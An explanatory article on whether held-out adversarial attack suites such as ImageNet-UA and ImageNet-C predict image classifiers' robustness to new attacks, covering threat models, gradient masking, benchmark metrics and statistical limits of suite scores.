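# Do held-out attack suites predict robustness to new adversaries?

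## What a held-out attack suite measures and what it is asked to predict

In machine learning, an attack is a procedure that changes an input to make a model fail. A defense is anything a designer does to stop attacks from working, most often a change to the model's training. A held-out attack suite is a fixed, published list of attacks that the designers of a defense leave out of training and design so that testers can later use them to score the defense. The score measures how well the defense worked against the listed attacks, but people usually want to know how well it will work against a future attacker with a new attack. Whether the score predicts this is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without definitions because "new", "robust" and "predict" each have more than one meaning.

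### The terms, with one photograph

OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) shows a photograph of a black swan after an attack that changed each pixel's red, green and blue values by at most 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. A standard neural network confidently misclassifies the altered image, though a person can still tell what it shows.

An input that someone has altered in this way is an *adversarial example*. Random noise of the same size would rarely have the same effect, because its pushes on the model's output mostly cancel out. The attacker instead computes the gradient of the model's loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is), which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that makes the model more wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a single step in that direction:

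$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and ε the size of the step. No pixel value changes by more than ε, but all the changes push the model's output in the same direction. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn, so tiny changes to an image with many pixels can have a large effect. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger version, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and returns the image to the permitted range after each one.

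That permitted range is part of the *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In the swan example, the attacker wants a wrong label, has full access to the network (a "white-box" attack) and may change each pixel value by up to 32. The last condition is usually written ‖x′ − x‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ 32, since the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance instead, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. Attacks limited in this way are called *ℓp attacks*. A threat model's *perturbation set* is all the altered images it permits. Many realistic attacks don't fit such a formula. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of malware, where the attacker may rewrite the program in any way that lets it still do its damage.

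The standard defense is *adversarial training*: attack the model while it is learning, and train it on the attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a contest,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

where S is the set of permitted changes δ. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. The usual measure of success is *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. (Work on language models more often reports the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the failure he wanted.) Against the strongest attacks they tried, Mądry and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, and over 89% on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

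Testers measure robust accuracy against the strongest attacks they have tried. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so testers search for it, and the search can miss it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy over the perturbation set.

### Why researchers began to hold attacks out

Early tests of adversarial training used the same attack for training and scoring. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that adversarial training cut a network's error from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST digits attacked with the same one-step method used in training. Carlini and colleagues later warned that scoring a defense on its training attack probably overstates its robustness. They also pointed out that many defenses stop the one-step attack almost perfectly, so stopping it is little evidence of robustness.

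The score can overstate a model's robustness in two ways. The first is *gradient masking*, in which the model learns to defeat the attacker's search method without removing the weakness. The loss becomes flat around each image, so an attack that follows gradients has no useful direction to follow. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) describe an MNIST model that did this. They trained it against gradient-following attacks in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and it appeared to resist all of them, but attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%. The model had learned to zero out faint pixels, which does stop small ℓ∞ changes. ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks can change a few pixels a lot, and against these the model had only hidden the gradients that an attacker would follow.

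The second way is that the model learns to resist one kind of change and stays weak against others. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained a model against small ℓ∞ noise and measured 71.0% accuracy under such noise. When the attacker could choose, for each image, between the noise and a rotation or shift (up to 30 degrees, up to 3 pixels), accuracy fell to 8.7%. Against rotations and shifts alone, the model's accuracy was about 9%, going by the averages they report, compared with 5.9% for an undefended model, so the training had helped very little. A model trained on rotations and shifts scored 0.0% under the noise.

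Some of this may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh proved that in a simple artificial task, where one strong feature and many weak ones all point to the label, no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes. An ℓ∞ attacker can slightly change every weak feature at once but cannot overturn the strong one, while an ℓ1 attacker can use the whole perturbation budget to overturn the strong one. The classifier has to rely on either the strong feature or the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh note that real images are more complicated, and the proof does not establish whether the same limit applies to them.

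Training against one distortion can even lower accuracy against others. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested adversarially trained image classifiers against 32 attacks of five types, including elastic warps, which move pixels instead of recoloring them. Training against large warps generally raised accuracy against large warps and lowered it against every other attack. However, when *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020) used elastic warps as ordinary training variation, without optimizing them against the model, accuracy improved against every unseen change except Gaussian ones.

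OpenAI concluded that ℓp tests are "insufficient to predict adversarial robustness against other distortion types" and recommended testing on distortions unlike those used in training. This work led to ImageNet-UA, a suite whose attacks designers are supposed to keep out of training.

A bad score on a held-out attack does not always disprove the claim made for a defense. If its designers claimed only that it withstands ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful ℓ∞ attack does not disprove that claim, as Carlini and colleagues note. It does suggest that the claim was too narrow to be very useful.

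### Three kinds of novelty

A "new" attack on the swan classifier could be any of three things.

A new attack could be a *new input from a known family*, where a family is a group of attacks that share one kind of change. For example, the attacker might run the familiar ℓ∞ attack on a photograph the model has never seen. Ordinary test sets already cover this case, and the 46% on CIFAR-10 is one such score.

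The new adversary could be a *new family of attacks made without regard to the defense*, such as a procedure that adds simulated snow to photographs and tunes the flakes to cause errors.

A new adversary could also use an *attack built against this defense*. The attacker reads the code, works out why existing attacks fail, and designs one that succeeds. If the defense masks its gradients, the attacker can estimate them by querying the model many times, or switch to a loss function whose gradients still work.

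A held-out suite tests a defense on new inputs and new attack families. It does not test attacks built against that defense, and no fixed list could include them, because they can only be designed once the defense exists. Such an attack can be added to a suite after it is published, but the suite will then be testing newer defenses with an attack built against an earlier one.

Security researchers make the same distinction with the terms *static* and *adaptive*. A static attack is fixed before the defense is built and is not changed in response to it. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned after the defense is complete, using knowledge of it. An attack can have white-box access and still be static. The snow attack, for example, may compute gradients through each model it faces and so produce different snowflakes for each one, but it is static because its procedure stays the same. Carlini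 and colleagues argue that running existing attacks at their default settings is not enough, because those attacks were tuned against older defenses and may work badly on a new one. They call resisting non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". When they wrote this, most newly proposed defenses had been broken soon after publication.

The term "unforeseen attack" blurs the distinction. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) defines it as an attack that the defense's designer does not know about and that leaves the image's true label unchanged. This definition includes attacks built later against that specific defense, but the six attacks the paper uses for scoring are all static.

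The boundary between known and new families is not sharp either. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 model on both ℓ∞ noise and rotations, and it kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could pick either. When he could blend a weaker dose of each, it kept 56.0%. On MNIST the same move cost 21 points, from 83.8% to 62.6%. Every ingredient had been in the training, and only the mixture was new. (Blending ℓ∞ with ℓ1 noise on CIFAR-10 cost just 3 points, so mixtures are not always dangerous.)

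### Three meanings of "predict"

Suppose a tester scores three defenses on a suite, and a year later somebody publishes an attack that was not in it. The numbers below are invented.

| Defense | Mean accuracy over the suite | Lowest accuracy on any one suite attack | Accuracy under the later attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 40% | 21% |
| B | 48% | 30% | 12% |
| C | 35% | 18% | 4% |

The suite predicted the *ranking* correctly, with A ahead of B and B ahead of C both on the suite and against the later attack. It predicted the *level* badly, since A kept 21% against that attack, compared with its suite mean of 62%. The suite also didn't provide a *guaranteed floor*, because the later attack pushed every defense below its worst score on the suite.

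How much this matters depends on the decision. An engineer who had to install one of the three defenses chose correctly from this table, but one who needed half of all attacked inputs to be handled correctly, and approved A because 62 is more than 50, made a serious mistake. The ranking can also be wrong when the levels are nearly right. If three defenses score 50%, 48% and 47% on the suite and then 47%, 49% and 50% under the later attack, every level is within three points but the ranking is reversed.

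Model rankings do reverse in practice when the attacks change. Kang and colleagues compared an ℓ∞-trained model with an ℓ2-trained one, using a score rather than accuracy, where 100 means roughly as good as a model trained against the attack being tested. The ℓ∞-trained model scored higher on ℓ∞ attacks, 89.1 to 79.6, but lower on average over six held-out attacks, 37.5 to 50.7. Choosing between them on ℓ∞ tests alone would therefore have favored the model that did worse on average against the six held-out attacks. This is a good argument for holding attacks out, but it leaves open whether results on those six would predict the ranking on a seventh.

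Forecasting a level also requires a rule for combining attacks. Most suites average over them. An attacker has no reason to average: for each input he can use whichever attack works. If c(x, a) is 1 when the model is still right about input x after attack a, and 0 otherwise, then

$$\operatorname{mean}_x \min_a c(x,a) \;\le\; \min_a \operatorname{mean}_x c(x,a) \;\le\; \operatorname{mean}_a \operatorname{mean}_x c(x,a)$$

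Accuracy against an attacker who picks the best attack for each input is never higher than accuracy on the single most damaging attack, which is never higher than the average across attacks. Tramèr and Boneh's noise-trained CIFAR-10 model averages 40.0% across two kinds of change to the input, but scores 8.7% when the attacker can choose the more damaging kind for each input.

A guaranteed floor is a much stronger requirement than a level or a ranking, and more testing alone cannot establish one. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. An attacker, however, looks for that failure on purpose. A *certificate* does give a floor, because it is a proof that no change inside a stated perturbation set alters the model's answer. But it covers only particular inputs and one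 perturbation set, so a proof about small ℓ∞ changes to the swan image does not cover snow or warps.

### Where the views part

There are three views of what a held-out score shows. The optimistic view is that a diverse suite samples future attacks, so a good score is fair evidence of robustness to attacks nobody has written yet. The deflationary view is that a suite only lengthens the list of known attacks, so a good score shows only that the defense resists the attacks on that list. The third view, from computer security, is that no finite suite, however diverse, bounds the success of an attacker who adapts to the defense.

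They disagree about questions that evidence can partly settle. One is whether scores carry over between sets of attacks. If a defense's results on half of a suite don't predict its results on the other half, they are unlikely to predict its results on attacks outside the suite. Another is how much adaptation changes the result. The suite score is still a usable rough estimate of robustness if an adaptive attacker lowers the defense's score by five points, but not if the attacker lowers it to zero.

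The last question is whether later attacks resemble earlier ones. Treating a suite as a sample assumes something close to *exchangeability*, meaning that the order in which attacks appear carries no information, so past attacks are a fair draw from the same pool as future ones. Attackers have a motive to break that assumption. Kang and colleagues mention online advertisers who perturb the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

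## The case that a diverse suite samples future attacks

Suppose a designer trains a classifier only against small pixel changes, and it then holds up against eight distortions that were not used in training, including warps and artificial snow. Luck could explain one such success, but eight are easier to explain if the classifier has become harder to fool in general. On the optimistic view, it should then also do reasonably well against an attack that nobody has written yet.

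Kang and colleagues built the first version of ImageNet-UA around this idea. They pointed out that nobody can score high on the suite by engineering a defense against a single attack. Their results also gave the idea some support, since training against ℓ2 noise alone substantially raised scores on five of the six held-out attacks, including warps and snow, which have little in common with ℓ2 noise. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023) later rebuilt the suite and formally defined the idea in a rewritten paper with the same title, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*.

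### Accuracy over a population of adversaries

Kaufmann and colleagues define the unforeseen robustness of a classifier f as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;A\sim\mathcal{A}}\Big[\min_{x'\in S_x^{A}}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big]$$

Here 𝒟 is a distribution of labeled images and 𝒜 is a distribution of adversaries. Each adversary A has its own perturbation set for each image. For the snow adversary and the swan photograph, the set contains every version of the photograph with a permitted amount of snow. The indicator 𝟏 equals 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong.

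Unforeseen robustness is a classifier's average score over many random draws of an image and an adversary. In each draw, the adversary searches its whole perturbation set for a version of the image that fools the classifier. The classifier scores one point if no such version exists and zero otherwise.

So the attacker draws a family at random, then uses the strongest attack within it. An attacker who draws snow has to use snow, even on an image where a warp would have worked.

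Kaufmann and colleagues add rules to keep the test fair. The adversary has white-box access and must be able to compute gradients through the defense. The designer may not use the test adversaries while building the defense.

To compute anything, they also need to say what 𝒜 is, and nobody knows which attacks a deployed system will face. They model the population of adversaries at deployment as a *categorical distribution* over a finite set, which means a list of attacks with a probability attached to each. Their list has eight attacks, all with the same probability:

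- JPEG, which alters the image's compressed encoding
- Elastic, which warps the image
- Wood, which overlays a pattern of concentric waves
- Glitch, which shifts the color channels inside horizontal bars
- Kaleidoscope, which overlays colored polygons
- Pixel, which averages the colors within blocks
- Snow, which adds snowflakes
- Gabor, which covers parts of the image with textured noise

The definition then reduces to a plain average, which they call Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy, or UA2:

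$$\mathrm{UA2}(f)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

Acc(A, ε<sub>A</sub>, f) is the classifier's accuracy under attack A at distortion size ε<sub>A</sub>. The benchmark has low, medium and high sizes, and "UA2" without a qualifier means medium. At that size people can still recognize most of the pictures: human raters correctly labeled 91.2% of the attacked images, compared with 95.4% of the clean ones. (Glitch was the worst for them, at 80.2%.)

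Each attack has adjustable settings, such as the intensity of every snowflake, and projected gradient descent tunes these to cause errors. This tuning causes most of the drop in accuracy. In one comparison, a random search with 1,000 tries per image left average accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient-based search lowered it to 7.2%. Like any robust accuracy found by search, a measured UA2 is only an upper bound, because a stronger search might find more errors.

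The eight attacks that replace 𝒜 can be read as the whole population of attacks or as a sample from a larger one. If they are the whole population, UA2 equals unforeseen robustness, apart from the limits of the search and the test images, but a ninth attack has probability zero and the score carries no information about it. If they are a sample from a population that includes attacks nobody has written, UA2 estimates the average accuracy over that population. The optimistic view needs the second reading, and it also needs a reason to think that the eight resemble random draws, which the definition does not supply.

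### The earlier score

The 2019 suite used a different measure, mean Unforeseen Attack Robustness, or mUAR:

$$\mathrm{mUAR}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{A}100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

The outer sum runs over six attacks: ℓ1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. Each attack has its own six distortion sizes. M is the model being tested. ATA, or adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy Kang and colleagues could get by training a model against the attack being scored. For example, if models trained against Snow averaged 60% accuracy on it and M averaged 30%, M would score 50 on Snow.

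Averaging over six attack sizes guards against a misleading choice of size. For example, one model trained against ℓ2 noise appeared to resist small warps but did not resist larger ones.

UA2 is easier to use for forecasting than mUAR because it is the share of attacked images that a model classifies correctly. A model can have an mUAR of 90 and still have low accuracy if the attacks are so strong that even specially trained models usually fail.

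### The analogy with damaged photographs

Kang and colleagues defended their approach by analogy with *distribution shift*, where a model is given data unlike its training data. Other researchers had already tested models on kinds of image damage left out of training, such as fog and blur, and had found the tests useful. Tests on attacks left out of training might be useful too.

The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took 15 types of ordinary image damage, from camera noise and motion blur to frost and JPEG artifacts, and applied each at five severities. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, and defined robustness as

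$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

This has the same outer form as the 2023 definition, with a random corruption c in place of the random adversary. It has no inner minimum because nobody searches for the most harmful version of each corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich argued that gains on the benchmark should indicate general gains, since the corruptions are "diverse and numerous".

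Some later evidence supports them. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. Everything that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these: larger models, self-attention layers (which let a network relate distant parts of an image), pretraining on more data, and *data augmentation* (training on altered copies of the training images). This is good evidence for the analogy, but ImageNet-C already contains four types of blur, so natural blur is closer to a new example of a known family than to a new family.

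They also tested larger shifts from the training data. On 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of familiar objects, a standard network misclassified 63.9%. The best combination of augmentations reduced this to 53.2%, and a larger model also helped. Self-attention and a tenfold increase in labeled pretraining data, which had both helped on ImageNet-C, barely changed the error rate. On photographs of storefronts, the error rate roughly doubled when the images came from France instead of North America, and none of the augmentations helped much. ImageNet-C results were therefore a good guide to robustness to natural blur, a mixed guide for renditions, and a poor guide for the change of country.

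In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tested the inference more directly. They wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C in how they changed a neural network's internal features. They set the severities so that a network with standard training had about the same error on the new set as on the old one (57.7% against 58.1%). Then they tested seven augmentation methods that had done well on ImageNet-C. The table shows how far each method's error fell below the standard network's. These differences were calculated from the errors given in the paper.

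| Augmentation method | Improvement on ImageNet-C (points) | Improvement on the dissimilar corruptions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method still beat standard training, and the top two kept their places, so ImageNet-C was a good guide to which method was best. But each method lost part of its advantage. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, lost nearly all of it, as its nine-point improvement on ImageNet-C shrank to one point.

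Mintun and colleagues think similarity is the explanation. In a small experiment, they trained networks on images overlaid with shifted copies of themselves. These networks got better at handling motion blur, although their training included no blur, because overlapping copies of an image look blurry. A corruption left out of training is therefore not new to a network if the training images include something that looks like it.

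This result is weaker evidence against the optimistic view than it first appears. Mintun and colleagues chose the new corruptions to be unlike the old ones, which is a harsher test than drawing both sets from one pool. Five other models, whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation, showed no consistent decline. The methods that held up better also tended to have broader training variation, as someone who believes in general robustness would expect.

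A suite can also stop being held out even if no one deliberately trains on it. Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that this has happened to ImageNet-C. Training sets scraped from the web contain blur and JPEG artifacts, so most of ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer new to models trained on them. Recent models score near the top, and it is unclear whether they generalize better or have seen the test distortions before.

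### Where the analogy is weaker

Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the probabilities in their definition to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world. Those frequencies are hard to measure, but they exist, and fog doesn't become rarer or thicker because classifiers have learned to handle it. Nobody has comparable frequencies for attack families, especially ones that don't exist yet, so the equal weights in UA2 are a convention.

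Robustness to random damage also differs from robustness to attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues scored six versions of one network on both. The version trained against ℓ2 attacks had the highest UA2, 13.9% compared with 1.6% for the undefended network, but the worst corruption error on ImageNet-C, 89.0 compared with 76.7 (lower is better, and AlexNet, an old network, scores 100 by definition). ImageNet-C scores did correlate with scores on the suite's distortions when these were not optimized against the model. The success of ImageNet-C therefore supports testing on unfamiliar distortions in general, but it is weaker evidence that scores on eight optimized attacks can predict robustness to a ninth.

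Kang and colleagues claimed that a model which does well on ImageNet-UA has shown robustness to things such as occlusion and simulated weather, which earlier attacks had not covered. They also wrote that ImageNet-UA "does not provide an exhaustive guarantee over all conceivable attacks".

### What eight independent draws would tell us

The optimistic view assumes that past and future attack families are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. If it is true, how well would a good score predict robustness to new attacks? None of the papers calculates this, so the calculations below are original.

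A test may use thousands of images, but when it is used to forecast robustness to new attacks, its sample size is the number of attacks, which is eight for UA2. Mintun and colleagues make the same point about corruptions, calling ImageNet-C a "tiny" dataset of corruptions because it has only 15 types.

Even the average depends on which attacks are in the suite. Kaufmann and colleagues recomputed UA2 for the ℓ2-trained network with different random starting points, and the results had a standard deviation of only 0.04 percentage points. But the network's accuracy on the eight individual attacks ranges from 0.3% to 39.7%, so a different eight could easily have given a different mean. If the eight scores are treated as independent draws, the standard error of their mean is about 4.3 points, roughly a hundred times the variation from random starts. A 95% interval for the average over all attack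 families then runs from about 4% to 24%, though this is rough because it comes from only eight skewed scores. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of attacks, so halving it would take about 32 attacks.

A suite average is thus a usable but imprecise forecast of average accuracy. Now consider somebody who wants assurance that the next attack won't break the defense. Call a defense "broken" by an attack family if its accuracy under that attack falls below a line fixed in advance, say 50%, and let p be the chance that a randomly drawn family breaks it. The chance of surviving n independent families is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If a defense survives all n, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run of successes would have had only a 5% chance:

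$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Independent attack families, all survived | 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one breaks the defense |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 19 | 15% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Surviving all eight core attacks therefore does not rule out a 30% chance that the next family succeeds. That figure is an upper bound, and a best estimate would be lower. Someone who began by treating every value of p as equally likely would put the chance at 10% after eight survivals. A single failure raises the upper bound to 47% for a defense that survives the other seven attacks.

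The row for 19 covers all the non-ℓp attacks in the 2023 code, eight core attacks and eleven extras. The 15% figure holds only if the designer used none of the nineteen to develop the defense, and Kaufmann and colleagues offer the extras partly for tuning defenses. A designer who tunes on the extras has only the eight core attacks left as held-out tests.

The effective sample size may be smaller than eight. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes two corruptions as overlapping when networks' robustness to one is correlated with their robustness to the other, and attacks can overlap in the same way. If the eight attacks behaved like four pairs of near-duplicates, the effective sample size would be four, and the upper bound would rise to 53%.

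The last calculation concerns the worst case and assumes only that the attacks are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution always meet this condition, but dependent attacks can too, such as those from programmers who all learned the same tricks, as long as the early attacks are no different on average from the late ones.

Take one fixed defense and rank all the attacks, the eight old ones and m new ones, by how much they lower its accuracy. If the attacks are exchangeable and there are no ties, each of the 8 + m is equally likely to be the most damaging. So

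$$P(\text{the most damaging attack is new})=\frac{m}{8+m}$$

With one new attack, the chance that it beats everything in the suite is 11%. The chance that at least one new attack does so is 50% with eight new attacks and 90% with 72. These probabilities hold for any distribution of attack strengths. The formula doesn't determine how much stronger the new attack will be, and the difference could be half a point or fifty.

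Under the same assumption, the expected accuracy against the hundredth attack is the same as against the first, so an operator has no reason to lower his forecast of the average as new attacks appear. The lowest accuracy, however, can only fall or stay the same as attacks accumulate. An operator who faces many unrelated attackers, each limited to one family, can plan around the suite average if he allows for its wide margin of error. But if a single attacker can choose from 80 families and the operator has tested only eight of them, there is a 90% chance that an untested family is more damaging than any in the suite.

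## The case that a fixed suite only lengthens the list of known attacks

The calculations above treated the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA as independent draws from the population of all attacks, but the attacks were not sampled. Kaufmann and colleagues wrote seven and adapted the eighth, Elastic, from earlier work, and all eight follow one recipe. On the deflationary view, a good score therefore shows that a defense resists attacks that follow this recipe, which attackers don't have to use.

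### The common template

Each attack in the suite is a function A. It takes an image x and a list of adjustable numbers δ, the *latent variables*, and returns an altered image A(x, δ). The perturbation set contains every image that the function can produce while δ stays within a size limit:

$$S_x^{A,\varepsilon}=\{A(x,\delta)\;:\;\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

where p is 2 or ∞. Within this set the attacker looks for the latent variables that make the classifier f most wrong:

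$$\delta_{\mathrm{adv}}=\underset{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\;L\big(f(A(x,\delta)),\,y\big)$$

(The published formula has "argmin", which must be a slip, since an attacker who wants any wrong answer needs a large loss.)

If A adds δ to the pixels, this is the ordinary ℓp attack. Other choices of A apply the ℓp limit to something else, such as the brightness of snowflakes.

Projected gradient descent does the searching, but it adjusts δ instead of the pixels themselves. If x′ is the altered image, the chain rule gives the direction of each step:

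$$\nabla_\delta L = J_A(\delta)^{\top}\,\nabla_{x'}L$$

Here ∇<sub>x′</sub>L shows how the loss changes with each pixel, and J<sub>A</sub> shows how each pixel changes with each latent variable. J<sub>A</sub> exists only if A is differentiable, which roughly means that the image changes smoothly with δ.

The Wood attack draws its rings with a sine wave whose value at a point (u, v), measured from the center of the rings, is sin(√(u² + v²)), so the pattern rises and falls with distance. Changing the latent variables, which are inputs to the sine, shifts the light and dark bands. The attack overlays the rings on the swan, runs the classifier, and works backward through the overlay and the sine to find which shifts would raise the loss. It does this 80 times. At medium strength, each latent variable must stay between −0.05 and 0.05.

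For Elastic, imagine an arrow at each of the photograph's 224 × 224 pixels. To color a pixel of the new image, the attack follows that pixel's arrow and copies the color at the other end:

$$x'(i,j)=x\big((i,j)+V(i,j)\big)$$

An arrow usually ends between pixels, so the attack blends the colors of the nearest four. Blending also makes the color change smoothly as the arrow moves, which provides the gradient. Unrelated arrows would scramble the picture, so the attack optimizes a rough set of arrows W and averages each one with its neighbors to get V. Kang and colleagues limited each arrow in W separately, while the 2023 suite limits the ℓ2 norm, which lets the attack concentrate its distortion in one part of the image. The two versions of Elastic therefore have different perturbation sets.

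All the attacks use the same search method and the same pixel gradient, so if the search fails against a model in one attack, it may fail in all eight. The results for DINOv2 ViT-large, a large image model trained without attacks, suggest this. It has the highest UA2 in the benchmark, 27.7%, and it kept 15.3% accuracy under an ordinary ℓ∞ attack with plain projected gradient descent. When Kaufmann and colleagues ran two stronger searches from AutoAttack, a popular fixed set of four attacks, its accuracy fell to 0.0%, while an adversarially trained network's fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. DINOv2 had seemed robust to the ℓ∞ attack only because the weaker search failed. The eight core attacks also use plain projected gradient descent, so part of the 27.7% may have the same cause.

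### What the selection criteria leave out

Kaufmann and colleagues wanted attacks that other researchers could run easily on many models. Each of their requirements is sensible for that purpose but also excludes attacks a real attacker could use.

| Requirement | Examples of what it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Fast to run | Brute-force searches, such as trying many rotations and shifts |
| Differentiable | Choices that don't vary smoothly, such as swapping one object for another |
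| Usable on any image dataset | Stickers for stop signs, or modified eyeglass frames that fool face recognition |
| No separate generative model | Pictures that a generative model edits or makes from scratch |
| Precisely bounded, with adjustable strength | Inputs that the attacker chooses freely |
| Preserves what the image shows | Attacks in which the content doesn't matter to the attacker |
| Effective on current models of different sizes | Attacks that current models resist but a future defense might not |

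Some of the omitted attacks are ordinary. Rotations and shifts cut the accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's noise-trained model to about 9%. Kang and colleagues left out stickers and eyeglass frames because each requires making a physical object and works on only one type of image. Those are good reasons to leave an attack out of a general benchmark, but they don't affect whether an attacker would use it.

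The last requirement in the table can bias the score in either direction. It favors attacks that work well on current models, so UA2 may understate a model's average accuracy over all attacks. But Carlini and colleagues point out that no attack is strongest against every model, and that the best attack on one model may do much worse on another. The chosen attacks could therefore work poorly against a new kind of defense with different weaknesses, and UA2 could overstate that defense's average accuracy.

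### What attackers can do instead

In 2018, before either version of the suite existed, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

- *Indistinguishable perturbation.* The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that no person could notice.
- *Content-preserving perturbation.* The attacker receives an input and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright detectors.
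- *Non-suspicious input.* The attacker may submit anything that looks real to a person, such as a face in a convincing disguise.
- *Content-constrained input.* The attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload. Spammers, for example, draw image advertisements from scratch.
- *Unconstrained input.* The attacker may submit anything at all. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition is in this position.

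Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attackers had to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) also argues that real attackers can make large, visible changes.

The ImageNet-UA attacks are content-preserving perturbations, and they cover only those that fit the template. The template holds x fixed and searches over δ, but attackers in the last three categories can choose x and may have no original image to alter.

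The simplest way to use that freedom is what Gilmer and colleagues call the *test set attack*, in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Training that raises UA2 can make this attack easier. The ℓ2 training that raised the UA2 of Kaufmann and colleagues' network also lowered its accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to 56.1%. An attacker submitting random test images would therefore need about 2.3 tries on average to fool the network, down from about 4.2 without that training. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, thought the number of such errors usually matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily and repeat them.

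Attackers may also not need machine learning. Researchers have fooled sign detectors with carefully placed stickers, but Gilmer and colleagues note that knocking the stop sign over or covering it with a bag takes less skill and works better. An attacker who wanted to get past both a face recognition system and a guard would choose a good prosthetic disguise over patterned glasses, which would fool only the machine.

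They also tried two crude attacks on the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which had resisted many attempts to break it with small ℓ∞ changes. One attack changed only the background around the handwritten digit, which they defined as every pixel more than two steps from a bright one, and it reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. The other drew a line at a random angle across the image. It needed no knowledge of the model and took a median of six tries to cause an error. People could still read the digits.

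This is strong evidence that resistance to small ℓ∞ changes doesn't carry over to large visible ones, but weaker evidence against a diverse suite. Mądry and colleagues had trained the model against only one family of attacks, and a suite that included an attack on backgrounds might have exposed the problem.

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest with no fixed list of attacks. Defenders would submit a model that labels images as "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers would have full access to the model and could submit any image that human judges unanimously labeled a bird or a bicycle. A single confident mistake would break the defense, and the first defense to survive 90 days would win the main prize. A defense would have to withstand every attack image already submitted just to enter.

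The proposal included a warm-up round with three fixed attacks. Brown and colleagues expected "uninteresting defenses" to pass it, and wrote one to show how easy this was. It adds a little random noise to each image and reports only the winning label. This completely stops two of the three attacks, though it doesn't correct the model's errors. One of the two searches along the boundary between "bird" and "bicycle", which the noise keeps shifting. The other estimates a gradient from small changes in the model's confidence, which the defense no longer reveals. The third attack tries rotations and shifts by brute force, so the defense doesn't affect it.

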